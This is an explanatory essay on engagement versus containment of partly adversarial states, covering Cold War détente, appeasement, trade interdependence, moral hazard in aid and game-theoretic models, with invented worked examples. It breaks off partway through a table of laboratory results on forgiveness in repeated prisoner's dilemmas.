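# Does engaging a partly adversarial actor reduce its risky behaviour or prolong it?

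## What engagement and containment mean, and how to tell whether either worked

Engagement and containment are two broad strategies governments use to deal with a dangerous rival while trying to avoid war. A government that engages a rival gives it benefits or contact (diplomatic recognition, trade, loans, technical help, regular talks) to change its behaviour. A government that contains a rival tries to limit its power and reach through denial, pressure and deterrence, without relying on its goodwill. The choice between them matters most with a partly adversarial actor, meaning a state or organisation that shares some of the government's interests, such as avoiding nuclear war, but opposes others.

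Western governments have disagreed for decades about whether to engage hostile regimes or isolate them. *Terms of Engagement* (Haass and O'Sullivan, 2000) describes how European countries and Japan held that trade and diplomatic contact preserve leverage over such regimes, while the United States preferred to isolate "rogue" states. Governments are now having a similar argument about whether to negotiate limits on AI with their rivals. Supporters of engagement claim that it stabilises the rival, meaning it lowers the danger the rival poses in a given year. Critics claim that it entrenches the rival, meaning it lengthens the time for which the rival can and will pose that danger. Both claims can be true, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as contradictory.

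### Engagement, containment and appeasement

The word "engagement" became popular in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration defended a policy of "constructive engagement" with apartheid South Africa. Its meaning has been unclear ever since, and Resnick (2001) devoted a journal article, *Defining Engagement*, to the problem. Haass and O'Sullivan point out that the United States "engages" nearly every country in the sense of interacting with it, so they reserve the word for strategies that depend to a significant degree on positive incentives. A government can use sanctions and military force alongside such a strategy, and an offer to lift a sanction is itself an incentive.

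George Kennan, then head of policy planning at the US State Department, set out the case for containment publicly in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947). He argued that Soviet leaders thought capitalism was doomed, so they had no timetable and would retreat without embarrassment when they met superior force, but would keep pressing wherever they found a gap. He therefore recommended patient counter-force at each point of pressure, since the pressure could not be "charmed or talked out of existence". He described an exhausted population, a lopsided economy and a party with no tested way of handing over power, and he expected long frustration to end in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He also warned against bluster, and wanted demands on Moscow to leave room for it to comply without losing face. The essay is the standard text on containment, although American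 Foreign Relations' *Containment*, a reference article, notes that Kennan's other speeches and reports sometimes departed significantly from it.

Appeasement means giving a rival what it demands in the hope of satisfying it, as Britain and France tried to do when they let Hitler take territory in the 1930s. Since then, people have mostly used the word as an accusation. In a 2003 chapter, reproduced in part in DebateUS's *Defining "Economic Engagement"*, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno lists scholars' terms for using economic ties as statecraft, among them "positive sanctions" and "economic inducement", and adds that critics call it "economic appeasement". But Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in December 1950 that while appeasement from weakness was futile, appeasement from strength might be the surest path to peace.

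Most real policies mix engagement and containment, and the practical disagreement is usually about how much of each to use and in what order. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, described détente (the easing of tension with the Soviet Union) as "both containment and an effort to relax tensions". An essay the Hoover Institution published after his death distinguishes détente from appeasement because Kissinger offered trade and arms control while still opposing Soviet expansion from the Middle East to southern Africa. In the American debate over China in the 1990s, some participants argued for a blend called "con-gagement", as Takagi recounts in a study for the Japan Institute of International Affairs. Even committed advocates of containment leave room for talks. The Atlantic Council's *Europe needs a 21st-century containment strategy toward Russia*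 (2026) declares the attempt to accommodate Russia a failure, yet the first pillar of its own plan is "deterrence before dialogue", which puts dialogue second without ruling it out.

### The dates

Containment of the Soviet Union began in 1947. Kissinger pursued détente from 1969, and the first strategic arms talks opened that November. In the same year, Willy Brandt's government in West Germany began Ostpolitik, its own opening to the communist East. Under this policy, West Germany came to deal with East Germany as a state and later backed loans to it. The high point of this period was the Helsinki accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted commitments on civil rights in return for recognition of Europe's borders. Détente ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Confrontation resumed for several years, until Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev began to negotiate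 in the mid-1980s. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

McCourt (2020), in *The End of Engagement*, dates American engagement with China from the normalisation of relations in 1979 and argues that it survived numerous crises before ending under the Trump administration.

### Instruments, with and without conditions

Recognition costs almost no money. It gives the rival standing and gives the state granting it an embassy and people to talk to. Ronald Neumann, a former US ambassador, complained in remarks published by the Washington Institute that the United States too often treats diplomatic relations as a reward for good conduct. When it withdraws them, it loses information and influence and makes a later return politically difficult.

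Trade and financial incentives include export credits, investment insurance, loans, aid, lower tariffs and entry to international economic institutions. Haass and O'Sullivan prefer benefits that continue only while the relationship does, such as a tariff rate or the regular deliveries of fuel oil that North Korea received in the late 1990s. A single large payment leaves the regime with no reason to keep its side of the bargain, and some reason to demand more next time. They concede that almost any economic incentive adds to a regime's foreign exchange, and that even if none of that money goes to weapons, it can free other money for them.

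Technical cooperation can serve as a reward, but Lawrence (2019), in *A Theory of Engagement with North Korea*, argues that its main use is to reveal something about a state's aims. Shared railways, power grids or reactors are slow to build and hard to undo, so a state with no intention of changing course would be unlikely to accept them. On this view, building them is a costly signal, meaning an act too burdensome for an actor with hostile aims to imitate. Dialogue demands little of anyone, so it is easy to start but not very informative. Governments also fund student exchanges, civil-society groups and training for foreign officers to reach people outside the leadership.

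Any of these can come with or without conditions. Conditional engagement ties benefits to stated behaviour and withdraws them if the behaviour worsens. Kissinger called this "linkage", as when he made Soviet access to American technology depend on Soviet help in getting out of Vietnam. Kahler and Kastner (2006), in *Strategic Uses of Economic Interdependence*, divide unconditional engagement by its purpose. In one version, economic ties constrain the rival, which keeps its aims but has too much to lose by acting on them. Christensen (2024) defends American trade with China on these grounds, arguing that production networks across East Asia have helped to deter war. In the other version, the ties are meant to transform the rival's aims. President George H. W. Bush appealed to this idea the day after Chinese troops killed protesters at Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when he said that commercial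 contacts had led to the "quest for more freedom" (China Books Review, 2025). He may have been right about the protesters, but the government that shot them was still in power.

Each version needs its own test. A conditional bargain produces results that can be checked, often within a year or two. A constraint succeeds when the behaviour it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. Transformation may take a generation, so its supporters can always argue that it needs more time.

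Conditional and transformative engagement also succeed under different conditions. Kahler and Kastner examined policies of South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China and found preliminary support for the view that conditional strategies work less well when the state offering the bargain is a democracy, while transformative strategies work better when the target is one. Haass and O'Sullivan regard a concentrated dictatorship as a good partner for a conditional deal, because a leader like Leonid Brezhnev could deliver what he signed, whereas the factions of 1990s Iran could not. Together, these claims suggest that the regimes best able to keep a bargain with a democracy are the ones that contact is least likely to transform, and that the democracy's own politics make it hard for it to keep its side.

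### Four outcomes that can move apart

People who say a policy towards a rival worked may mean its effect on the risk of war or accident, the dangerous programme itself (such as an arsenal or a reactor), the rival's resources, or the rival's hold on power. An improvement in one is weak evidence of an improvement in the others.

During détente in the 1970s, the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing, but the risk of war does not seem to have grown with it. Kissinger's critics took the arsenal's growth as proof that Moscow was using the talks as cover. Yet interviews with senior Soviet officers after the cold war, which the Hoover Institution essay relies on, suggest that the military leadership had given up the idea of winning a nuclear war by the early 1970s, and that the later growth was mainly inertia in the arms industry. Retired officers have reasons to remember themselves as prudent. But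 if the account is even roughly correct, someone judging the decade by warhead numbers would have reached the opposite verdict from someone judging it by the risk of war, even if both had good data.

Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea accepted restraints on its nuclear capability and received economic and political benefits. Haass and O'Sullivan, writing while the agreement was in force, judged that it had been critical in minimising the nuclear threat on the peninsula. But it also added to the dictatorship's resources by supplying fuel, which the regime was short of.

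Critics of engagement care most about its effect on a regime's hold on power, but containment may strengthen that hold too. Kennan observed that once the Soviet leaders had declared capitalism abolished at home, they needed a menace abroad to justify the secret police. Stalin was defending the "organs of suppression" on this ground as early as 1924. Western pressure could therefore help the regime justify its repression. Western friendliness would not necessarily have removed that justification, since Kennan also held that the foreign threat was largely a fiction, which the leaders would maintain whatever foreigners did.

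Some effects fall on countries outside the relationship. Haass and O'Sullivan warn of moral hazard, the incentive to keep a problem alive because one is paid or courted for managing it. A poor regime that sees America pay North Korea to give up its programme may start one of its own to sell. They also find a benefit in the case of Iraq. America tried engagement there from 1988 to 1990, and it failed so visibly when Iraq invaded Kuwait that Arab governments could not blame the invasion on American hostility. That made it easier to assemble the coalition against Saddam Hussein.

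### Lower yearly risk, longer life

Engagement can stabilise an actor and entrench it at the same time, so that the risk of disaster falls in each year but rises over the actor's lifetime. If an actor has a yearly risk *p* of causing a disaster and lasts *T* years, the chance of at least one disaster in its lifetime is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. For example, a contained regime with a yearly risk of 2% that lasts 10 years has a cumulative risk of about 18%. If engagement halves the yearly risk to 1% but the regime lasts 25 years, the cumulative risk is about 22%.

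| Assumption | Yearly risk | Lifetime | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 2% | 10 years | 18.3% |
| Engagement, lifetime unchanged | 1% | 10 years | 9.6% |
| Engagement, break-even | 1% | 20.1 years | 18.3% |
| Engagement, longer lifetime | 1% | 25 years | 22.2% |
| Containment that also prolongs the regime | 2% | 15 years | 26.1% |

The break-even point is about 20 years. For small risks, the cumulative risk is close to the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, so a policy that halves the yearly risk lowers the cumulative risk as long as it makes the regime last less than twice as long.

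These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they help show that the answer depends partly on how long the regime would have lasted under pressure. If containment gives the rulers the excuse that Kennan described and they last 15 years instead of 10, the cumulative risk under containment is 26%, and engagement is the safer choice even though the regime then lasts 25 years.

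The comparison also leaves out any risk after the regime falls. Kennan himself thought a split in the Communist Party could plunge Russia into chaos, which would be dangerous in a state with nuclear weapons. If whatever replaces the contained regime carries a risk of more than about 0.33% a year over the remaining 15 years, engagement is the less risky policy over the full 25 years after all.

The calculation also leaves out the value of delay. The Hoover Institution essay defends détente partly because it gave the United States time to recover from Vietnam and economic trouble. The Atlantic Council argues that, with Russia, talks without military backing instead give the aggressor time to build strength. Delay can help either party, so an assessment has to establish which one it helps in each case.

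### Why the verdict is hard to reach

Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. In the example above, ten years pass without a disaster 82% of the time under containment and 90% of the time under engagement. The most likely outcome under either policy is therefore a decade with no disaster, even though containment is twice as dangerous in any given year. So researchers rely on indirect signs such as arms levels, crises, trade and the rival's apparent intentions.

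An actor's intentions are especially hard to judge. Lawrence notes that some specialists think North Korea regards nuclear weapons as essential to its identity, while others think it would give them up in a safer environment, and that its observable nuclear behaviour up to 2019 could neither prove nor falsify either view. *North Korea's Engagement*, a conference report from Kim Dae-jung's presidency in South Korea, records a similar split among specialists of that time. Some thought the North's growing dependence on aid was pushing it towards reform, while others denied that this dependence had changed the regime's intentions. Haass and O'Sullivan write that China's political system was far more moderate than it would have been without American engagement. That may be true, but it is just as hard to verify, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without that engagement.

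Comparing many countries does not remove the difficulty, because governments do not choose whom to engage at random. Engaged and contained actors already differed before anyone chose a policy, which is known as the selection effect. Haass and O'Sullivan credit American encouragement and incentives with helping South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear path, against failures in Iran and Iraq. But several of the countries that gave it up were friends of the United States, and three had just inherited Soviet weapons. Haass and O'Sullivan explain the failures by saying that Iran and Iraq "presumably" thought such weapons essential to their survival, which comes close to inferring the motive from the result.

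The bias can also make engagement look less effective than it is. If governments reserve engagement for their worst cases, it will have a poor record even if it helps. In 1994, for example, the US government turned to a deal with North Korea after it had struggled to win support for sanctions and the US military had doubted that bombing would work.

The verdict also depends on when the assessment ends. In the worked example, engagement cuts the cumulative risk from 18% to under 10% by year ten, and the advantage disappears only after year 20. Judgements of détente have also reversed several times. In 1976, with Soviet-backed forces ahead in Angola, Reagan could call it a one-way street. After 1989 its defenders could point out that the Helsinki commitments, which Moscow never meant to honour, had eroded the legitimacy of Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. The Hoover Institution essay concludes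 that détente worked, and cites fewer armed conflicts between 1969 and 1977 than in the years just before and after. It also counts in détente's favour that early successes tempted the Soviet Union into costly interventions, ending in Afghanistan. This standard is generous, because it counts both Soviet restraint and Soviet overreach as successes, which makes it hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

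Containment can be examined in the same way. Kennan asked what would become of Russia if the West could contain Soviet power for ten to fifteen years. In 1962, fifteen years after his essay, the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The breakup he had thought possible came 29 years after that, and those years included a decade of détente.

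## Formal models: when benefits change a rival's behaviour and when they prolong it

Formal models help to show what would have to be true for détente or any other policy to work, but they cannot settle whether it did. A formal model is a simplified, usually mathematical, account of a choice. Its author specifies who the players are, what each wants and what each knows, then works out what they would do. Models of engagement lead to opposite conclusions mainly because their authors make different assumptions about what the rival wants and what the benefits reward.

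### Fearful and ambitious rivals

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of why a rival builds up its forces. In the spiral model, the rival arms because it is afraid. Threats frighten it further, so it arms more, and two states that both wanted to be left alone can end up at war. Concessions calm such a rival. In the deterrence model, the rival arms because it wants something that other states have. Concessions encourage it, because they suggest it can get more, and only firmness stops it. A new tank division is consistent with either motive, so a government usually doesn't know which kind of rival it faces.

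According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes on Jervis's argument, concessions to an ambitious rival tend to go wrong because an aggressor usually knows that it is one, assumes that everyone else knows it too, and so takes any concession as a sign of weakness. The exception is an aggressor that doesn't see itself as one, such as Wilhelmine Germany, which the notes describe as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Appeasing such a state may be safer, presumably because a state that believes itself innocent has less reason to think that others are giving way out of fear. A government therefore has to guess both what its rival wants and how the rival sees itself.

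A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the guess matters. Suppose that the government's losses, in arbitrary units of harm, are as follows.

| Policy | Loss if the rival is fearful | Loss if the rival is ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 12 | 8 |
| Engagement | 4 | 16 |
| Engagement, with timely withdrawal of benefits | 4 | 11 |

Containing a fearful rival leads to a loss of 12 because the threats set off a spiral, and engaging an ambitious one leads to a loss of 16 because the benefits strengthen a state that intends to use its strength. If *p* is the probability that the rival is fearful, the expected loss is 4*p* + 16(1 − *p*) from engagement and 12*p* + 8(1 − *p*) from containment. The two are equal, at 10, when *p* is 0.5, so engagement is the better policy if the rival is more likely than not to be fearful.

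Now suppose the government can withdraw the benefits once it sees the rival misusing them, so the loss from engaging an ambitious rival falls from 16 to 11. The break-even probability drops to 3/11, or about 0.27, so engagement is worth trying even with a rival that is probably ambitious.

The threshold depends only on how much each mistake adds to the government's loss. Engaging an ambitious rival leads to a loss of 16, compared with 8 for containing it. Containing a fearful rival leads to a loss of 12, compared with 4 for engaging it. Each mistake adds 8, so the government should act on whichever motive is more likely. Timely withdrawal reduces the extra loss from engaging an ambitious rival to 3, so the government can engage even when the rival is somewhat more likely to be ambitious than fearful.

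This also means that people can agree on a policy without agreeing about the rival. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that the rival is fearful at 40% and another puts it at 60%. With the original numbers, the first prefers containment, with an expected loss of 9.6 against 11.2 for engagement, while the second prefers engagement, with an expected loss of 8.8 against 10.4 for containment. If the government can withdraw the benefits in time, both should favour engagement. Specialists who disagree about whether North Korea would ever give up its weapons might find it easier to agree on the terms of a deal than on the character of the regime.

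But to stop in time, the government has to notice the misuse and be willing to act on it, even if its own exporters and banks are making money. If there is only an even chance that it will do both, the expected loss from engaging an ambitious rival is 13.5 and the threshold goes back up to about 0.41.

### Finding out which rival it is

If the rival is equally likely to be fearful or ambitious, engagement and containment each produce an average loss of 10. A government that knew the rival's motive would engage a fearful one, losing 4, and contain an ambitious one, losing 8, for an average loss of 6. A government that doesn't know the motive should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4 units to learn it. Asking the rival wouldn't help, since both kinds would claim to be fearful.

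Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose, for example, that winning the other side's trust is worth 10 to any rival. By pulling troops back from a border, a fearful rival would lose 3, because it gives up some protection, and an ambitious rival would lose 12, because it gives up the invasion it was planning. Overall, the fearful rival would gain 7 by withdrawing and the ambitious one would lose 2, so only the fearful one withdraws, and the other side can tell them apart. Kydd later developed the argument into the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

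A gesture reveals a rival's motives only if it is large enough to deter an ambitious state but small enough for a fearful one to make. If a smaller withdrawal lowered the fearful rival's payoff by 1 and the ambitious rival's by 4, both would make it and the other side would learn nothing. If a larger one lowered the fearful rival's payoff by 11, not even the fearful rival would make it. Some theorists think that well-meaning states can always find a gesture between these extremes, while others think that fear will usually prevent them from trying. Yoder and Haynes (2020) examined this dispute by testing Kydd's model on human subjects in a laboratory.

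Kydd's historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who made a series of concessions at the end of the cold war. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops, and he asked for nothing in return. The cut would have set back a government planning to attack Western Europe, which suggests that the Soviet Union was not planning to. But the Soviet government was also short of money, so it had reasons to shrink its army whatever its aims were.

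In this example, the rival has to give something up to send the signal. Conditional engagement changes the rival's calculation because the engager rewards good behaviour. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which a strict policy of rewarding cooperation and punishing its absence helps induce cooperation in the short term but conflicts with building trust in the long term. The example above shows how this can happen. If the engager offers a reward of 3 for withdrawing the troops, the ambitious rival comes out ahead by 1 (10 + 3 − 12) and withdraws them too. The border is safer, which may have been the aim, but the engager can no longer tell from the withdrawal whether the rival is ambitious. It could easily mistake several years of rewarded compliance for a change in the rival's intentions.

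Policymakers argue that sanctions deter states that sponsor terrorists but backfire against "hosts", states that merely have terrorists on their territory. Bapat, De la Calle and Hinkkainen (2016), in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, argue that governments often can't tell sponsors from hosts, and that punishing sponsors while cooperating with hosts gives sponsors a reason to pose as hosts. Sponsors gain more from doing so when hosts are treated more generously.

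### Appeasement when the rival is getting stronger

A government may not be able to wait for a costly signal, especially if the rival is growing stronger every year. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modelled the problem that Britain faced in the 1930s. A declining state doesn't know how much a rising state wants. It would rather meet limited demands than fight, but if the rising state's aims are unlimited, it would rather fight as early as possible, before it loses more strength. Standing firm early lets it fight from a better position but raises the chance of an unnecessary war. In equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing only its own strategy, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

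A crude example shows why. Suppose the declining state would lose 10 by fighting now, 12 by fighting next year, and 3 by conceding enough to satisfy a rival with limited aims. If it concedes and the rival comes back for more, it loses 3 and then 12. Conceding is the better choice if the probability of limited aims is above about 42%. If the state is declining so quickly that it would lose 20 in a war next year, the probability has to be above 65%.

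In effect, the declining state trades concessions for information, because it learns something from how the rival responds to each one. This account of appeasement is more sympathetic than the usual one. Whether British policy in the 1930s was right still depends on how likely it looked at the time that Germany's aims were limited, and on how much strength Britain lost by waiting. But a reasonable gamble can end badly, so the outbreak of war isn't enough to show that the policy was irrational.

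The usual objection to appeasement is that other states are watching and may take it as a sign of weakness. Economists formalised this objection in 1982 with the example of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. The store starts a price war with the first, even at a loss, because otherwise the rest would conclude that it was weak and enter its markets too. American presidents have justified wars in distant countries on similar grounds.

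Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that this reasoning leaves out the limits on states' resources. In his models a central power faces two possible challengers, one after the other. The central power may be strong or weak, and only it knows which. If its resources are unlimited, even a weak power may benefit from fighting the first challenger in order to look strong to the second. If they are limited, the first fight can leave it so depleted that the second challenger attacks. Conceding to the first challenger saves the forces that deter the second. When fighting would cause very heavy losses, or when the stakes are either very high or very low, the central power appeases in every equilibrium Treisman finds. And if even strong powers appease, observers have no reason to take a concession as evidence of weakness.

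Treisman illustrates the argument with the British Empire, whose selective concessions seem to have slowed its decline, and with Spain under Philip IV, which fought to protect its reputation and seems to have declined faster as a result. Two cases are limited evidence, and Treisman claims only that appeasement often seems to work better than fighting to demonstrate resolve. He also notes that researchers have found only sketchy evidence that states which back down come to be seen as irresolute.

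In Treisman's model, the central power may be right to appease a challenger that it considers beyond reform, because doing so helps it protect itself elsewhere. This is awkward for supporters of engagement, many of whom hope that concessions will reform the rival. Treisman acknowledges that if the challenger's long-run aims are unlimited, the concession only postpones the fight. A government can therefore have good reasons to make a deal that leaves the rival as dangerous as before, or more so. But no state should give way to a challenger that intends to destroy it in a single round.

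### Trade as a restraint and as a source of arms

Trade differs from a one-off concession because it continues and changes the rival's economy. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how this could become a source of power, as people inside a trading partner come to depend on the trade. If a region sells most of its crop to one foreign country, its farmers and merchants have a strong interest in good relations with that country, and they will press their own government to maintain them.

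The influence depends on the trade mattering more to one partner than to the other, which is why Hirschman emphasised asymmetries in economic relations in *Beyond asymmetry*, a later essay looking back at the book. Eichengreen (2026) describes what Hirschman called the "influence effect", by which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than it hurts itself. Hirschman was thinking mainly of Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s, so the mechanism is available to governments of any kind. The mechanism can also work against the engager. Companies that profit from trade with a rival have a strong reason to lobby against cutting it off, and if they succeed, the engager can't carry out the timely withdrawal that makes engagement with an ambitious rival worth the risk.

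Dependence on trade doesn't always make a state more peaceful. Liberal theorists hold that trade raises the cost of war, while realists hold that dependence makes a state vulnerable, so it may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* notes that considerable evidence supports both claims. Copeland (2015), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, tries to reconcile them with a theory based on leaders' expectations of future trade, which he applies to cases from the Napoleonic wars to the crises of the cold war. He argues that leaders who expect trade to continue want peace, because the trade adds to their country's long-term power, while leaders who depend on trade and expect to lose it have a reason to fight while they still can.

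Suppose a state gains 5 a year from trade and values each year's gain at 0.9 times the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9). If it expects the trade to continue indefinitely, the trade is worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50. If a war would end the trade but bring a net gain of 20 before counting the lost trade, the state will keep the peace. If it expects the trade to stop after this year anyway, keeping the peace preserves only 5, and war becomes attractive even though this year's trade is the same.

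If Copeland is right, conditional engagement involves a tension. The engaging government wants to be able to withdraw the benefits, to limit its losses if the rival turns out to be ambitious. But trade restrains a rival best when the rival expects it to last, and frequent threats to cut it off give the rival less reason to expect that. A threat tied to clearly defined conduct should do less damage than a general one, because the rival can keep the trade by behaving well, as long as the government does not keep changing the rules.

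The effect of benefits also depends on how the rival uses the money. Treisman cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that appeasement can work if aggression is an "inferior good" for the rival, meaning something it wants less of as it gets richer, just as people eat fewer potatoes when they can afford meat. However, trade makes both partners richer, and each can spend its gains on arms. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield called this effect a security externality in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), and argued that it gives states more reason to trade freely with allies than with adversaries.

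Both could be right about different rivals. Wealth gives a state more means to arm but may also reduce its desire to. Economists have since studied how large each effect is likely to be, using models that include the decision to arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) survey this work in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, examining how openness to trade changes the incentive to arm, through which channels, and when the result is war or peace.

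In the example of the fearful and ambitious rivals, the loss from engaging an ambitious rival is larger if it spends its gains on arms. If that raises the loss from 16 to 24, the government should engage only if the probability that the rival is fearful is above two-thirds. A rival can eventually turn almost any income into weapons, as Haass and O'Sullivan conceded, but selling it machine tools for making missiles lets it arm much faster than selling it grain.

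### Paying for a problem that lasts

Moral hazard can prolong a danger even if the actor has no hostile aims, because the actor may want the payments to continue. *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) models a government with terrorists on its territory. The United States gives the government military aid only while the terrorist campaign continues, so the government has little incentive to defeat the terrorists quickly. Bapat offers the model as part of an explanation of why the United States keeps giving such aid despite its poor record.

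In a simple case, a foreign government pays an actor 3 in each period that a problem persists. The actor could end the problem at a one-off cost of 2 and would gain 1 per period from then on. The discount factor is again 0.9, so a stream of 1 per period is worth 10.

| What the actor does | Calculation | Value to the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the problem and the payments | 3 × 10 | 30 |
| Ends the problem and loses the payments | (1 × 10) − 2 | 8 |
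| Ends the problem, with payment only while it stays solved | (4 × 10) − 2 | 38 |

Under the first arrangement, the actor prolongs the problem. If the foreign government instead pays the same 3 only while the problem stays solved, the actor solves it, because solving it is worth 38 and prolonging it is worth nothing.

The example also shows that the aid can be the reason the problem persists. Without any payments, the actor would end the problem unprompted, because ending it would be worth 8 and keeping it would be worth 0. Any payment above 0.8 a period is enough to make the actor keep the problem instead.

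Changing the payment rule works only if the actor believes the new rule. Once the problem is gone, the foreign government will be tempted to stop paying. Suppose the actor expects to keep collecting 3 a period if it does nothing, and assigns probability *q* to the foreign government keeping its promise to pay after the problem is solved. Ending the problem is then worth 8 + 30*q*, which exceeds the 30 from doing nothing only if *q* is above about 73%. The actor could easily put *q* lower than that if the foreign government has broken its promises before, or may soon lose an election to opponents of the deal.

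Not every recipient will behave this way. *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) compares two countries that received American help after terrorist attacks. After the 2002 Bali bombing, the United States stepped up military cooperation with Indonesia and created an elite force there to fight Jemaah Islamiya, the group behind the attack. After the 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, American aid to Yemen surged and helped set up a paramilitary force. By 2015 Indonesia had virtually eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism from its territory, while al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula controlled nearly the whole southern half of Yemen.

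In the worked example, an actor that gains more than 3.2 a period from ending the problem will end it even though the payments then stop. Indonesia's elected government may have been in that position, since voters tend to punish governments that fail to protect them. But Yemen also had a much weaker state, and may have failed more from lack of ability than from lack of incentive. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot establish how common moral hazard is.

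### When the payer cannot see what the actor is doing

In the example, everyone can see whether the problem still exists. Often a government sees an attack or a riot but can't tell whether its partner was negligent or unlucky. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent such disturbances, as Rome did with the client states on its borders. In each period, the government either holds back or intervenes with force, which hurts both sides. If it holds back, the local authority decides, unseen by the government, whether to make an effort at prevention. A disturbance of random size follows, and large ones are more likely if the authority has made no effort.

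The best arrangement available to the government and the authority alternates between cooperation and punishment. During cooperation, the authority makes an effort because a large disturbance may lead the government to intervene. When the government does intervene, the authority has been trying, so the government punishes it for bad luck. The government has to intervene anyway, because the authority would stop trying if large disturbances had no consequences.

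The interventions are temporary because the government can't commit to longer ones. Using force hurts the government too, so it will do so only if it expects cooperation to resume afterwards. Harsher interventions therefore have to be shorter. If the government could commit to intervening permanently after a bad enough disturbance, the threat would be stronger, the government would need to carry it out less often, and both sides would be better off. Engagers that rely on suspending benefits may face a similar difficulty, because everyone knows they want to resume business.

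The basic model contains no payments, but Padró i Miquel and Yared add them in an extension, where the government rewards the authority for avoiding large disturbances (the arrangement worth 38 in the example above). If both sides are patient enough, the relationship can settle into either of two patterns. After a run of calm, the government pays repeatedly and never uses force. After too many large disturbances, it uses force repeatedly and never pays. The same two players with the same aims can end up in either pattern, depending partly on luck. It is therefore risky to infer a rival's motives from how engagement turned out. A historian who compared a peaceful relationship with a violent one might wrongly conclude that the local authorities had wanted different things.

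Interventions also become more frequent, harsher and shorter when restraint becomes harder for the authority, for instance because it has to antagonise powerful factions at home. A government that sees more violations may therefore be dealing with a weaker partner rather than a more hostile one.

The model fits weak clients better than great powers. The paper applies it to early Rome, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars, where the government could send in troops. The United States could not have punished the Soviet Union in this way without risking nuclear war. Against a rival of that size, an engager may have little leverage beyond withholding the benefits, so it matters even more that the rival would miss them.

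### Five questions for any engagement policy

Between them, the models make the choice depend on the answers to five questions:

1. Does the actor pose a danger because it is afraid or because it is ambitious?
2. Can the engager withdraw the benefit in time, and would it really do so?
3. Does the benefit feed the dangerous capability?
4. Can the engager observe the behaviour that it is paying for?
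5. Does payment depend on the problem lasting, or on its staying solved?

The first question is the hardest to answer, because an ambitious actor will try to conceal its motive. The other four are mostly about policy design, and the engager can investigate them before it signs anything. They also determine how much the first one matters. In the example of the two rivals, containing an ambitious rival brings a loss of 8. If the engager chose a benefit with little military use, monitored the rival closely and could stop quickly, it might reduce the loss from engaging an ambitious rival to less than 8. Engagement would then be the better policy whatever the rival's motive. If engaging an ambitious rival could instead lead to a disaster with a loss of 100, the engager would need to be at least 92% confident that the rival was only afraid.

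## Laboratory and survey experiments on conciliation

Researchers cannot randomly choose which rival governments to engage and which to contain, but they can randomly assign people in a laboratory to similar treatments, which removes the selection effect. However, the rival in these experiments is a computer program or a stranger at another computer, and the prize is a few dollars.

### A game with accidents

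The standard game for studying conciliation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, a player who cooperates might lose 2 points and give the other player 8. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one cooperates, that player loses 2 and the defector gains 8. Defecting saves 2 points whatever the other player does, so someone who cares only about points should defect if there is only one round. When the same two people play repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate, because defecting now may lose them the other's cooperation later.

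Each player resembles a partly adversarial actor. Both want to avoid mutual defection, but each would do best by defecting while the other cooperates. In policy terms, cooperating might mean observing an arms limit or delivering promised fuel, and defecting might mean cheating on the limit or stopping the deliveries. The game does not represent a rival that would rather fight than accept any settlement, because both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.

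A government often can't tell whether an apparent violation was deliberate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, built this problem into a repeated cooperation game. They recruited 384 people at Harvard between September 2009 and October 2010, and in the main versions a computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1/8. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's final move, not whether it had been reversed. After each round the game continued with a probability of 7/8, for an average of eight rounds, and then players moved on to a new partner. Cooperating always took 2 points from the player and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version.

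With so many errors, two players who always meant to cooperate would have a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without an accidental defection. How a player responds to apparent cheating therefore matters in almost every game.

### Patience and retaliation

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency (not punishing a first defection) from forgiveness (returning to cooperation after punishing one). They estimated how many people used each of a range of strategies, then simulated what each strategy would earn against that mixture. Some of the results, in expected points per game, were as follows.

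| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 21.04 |
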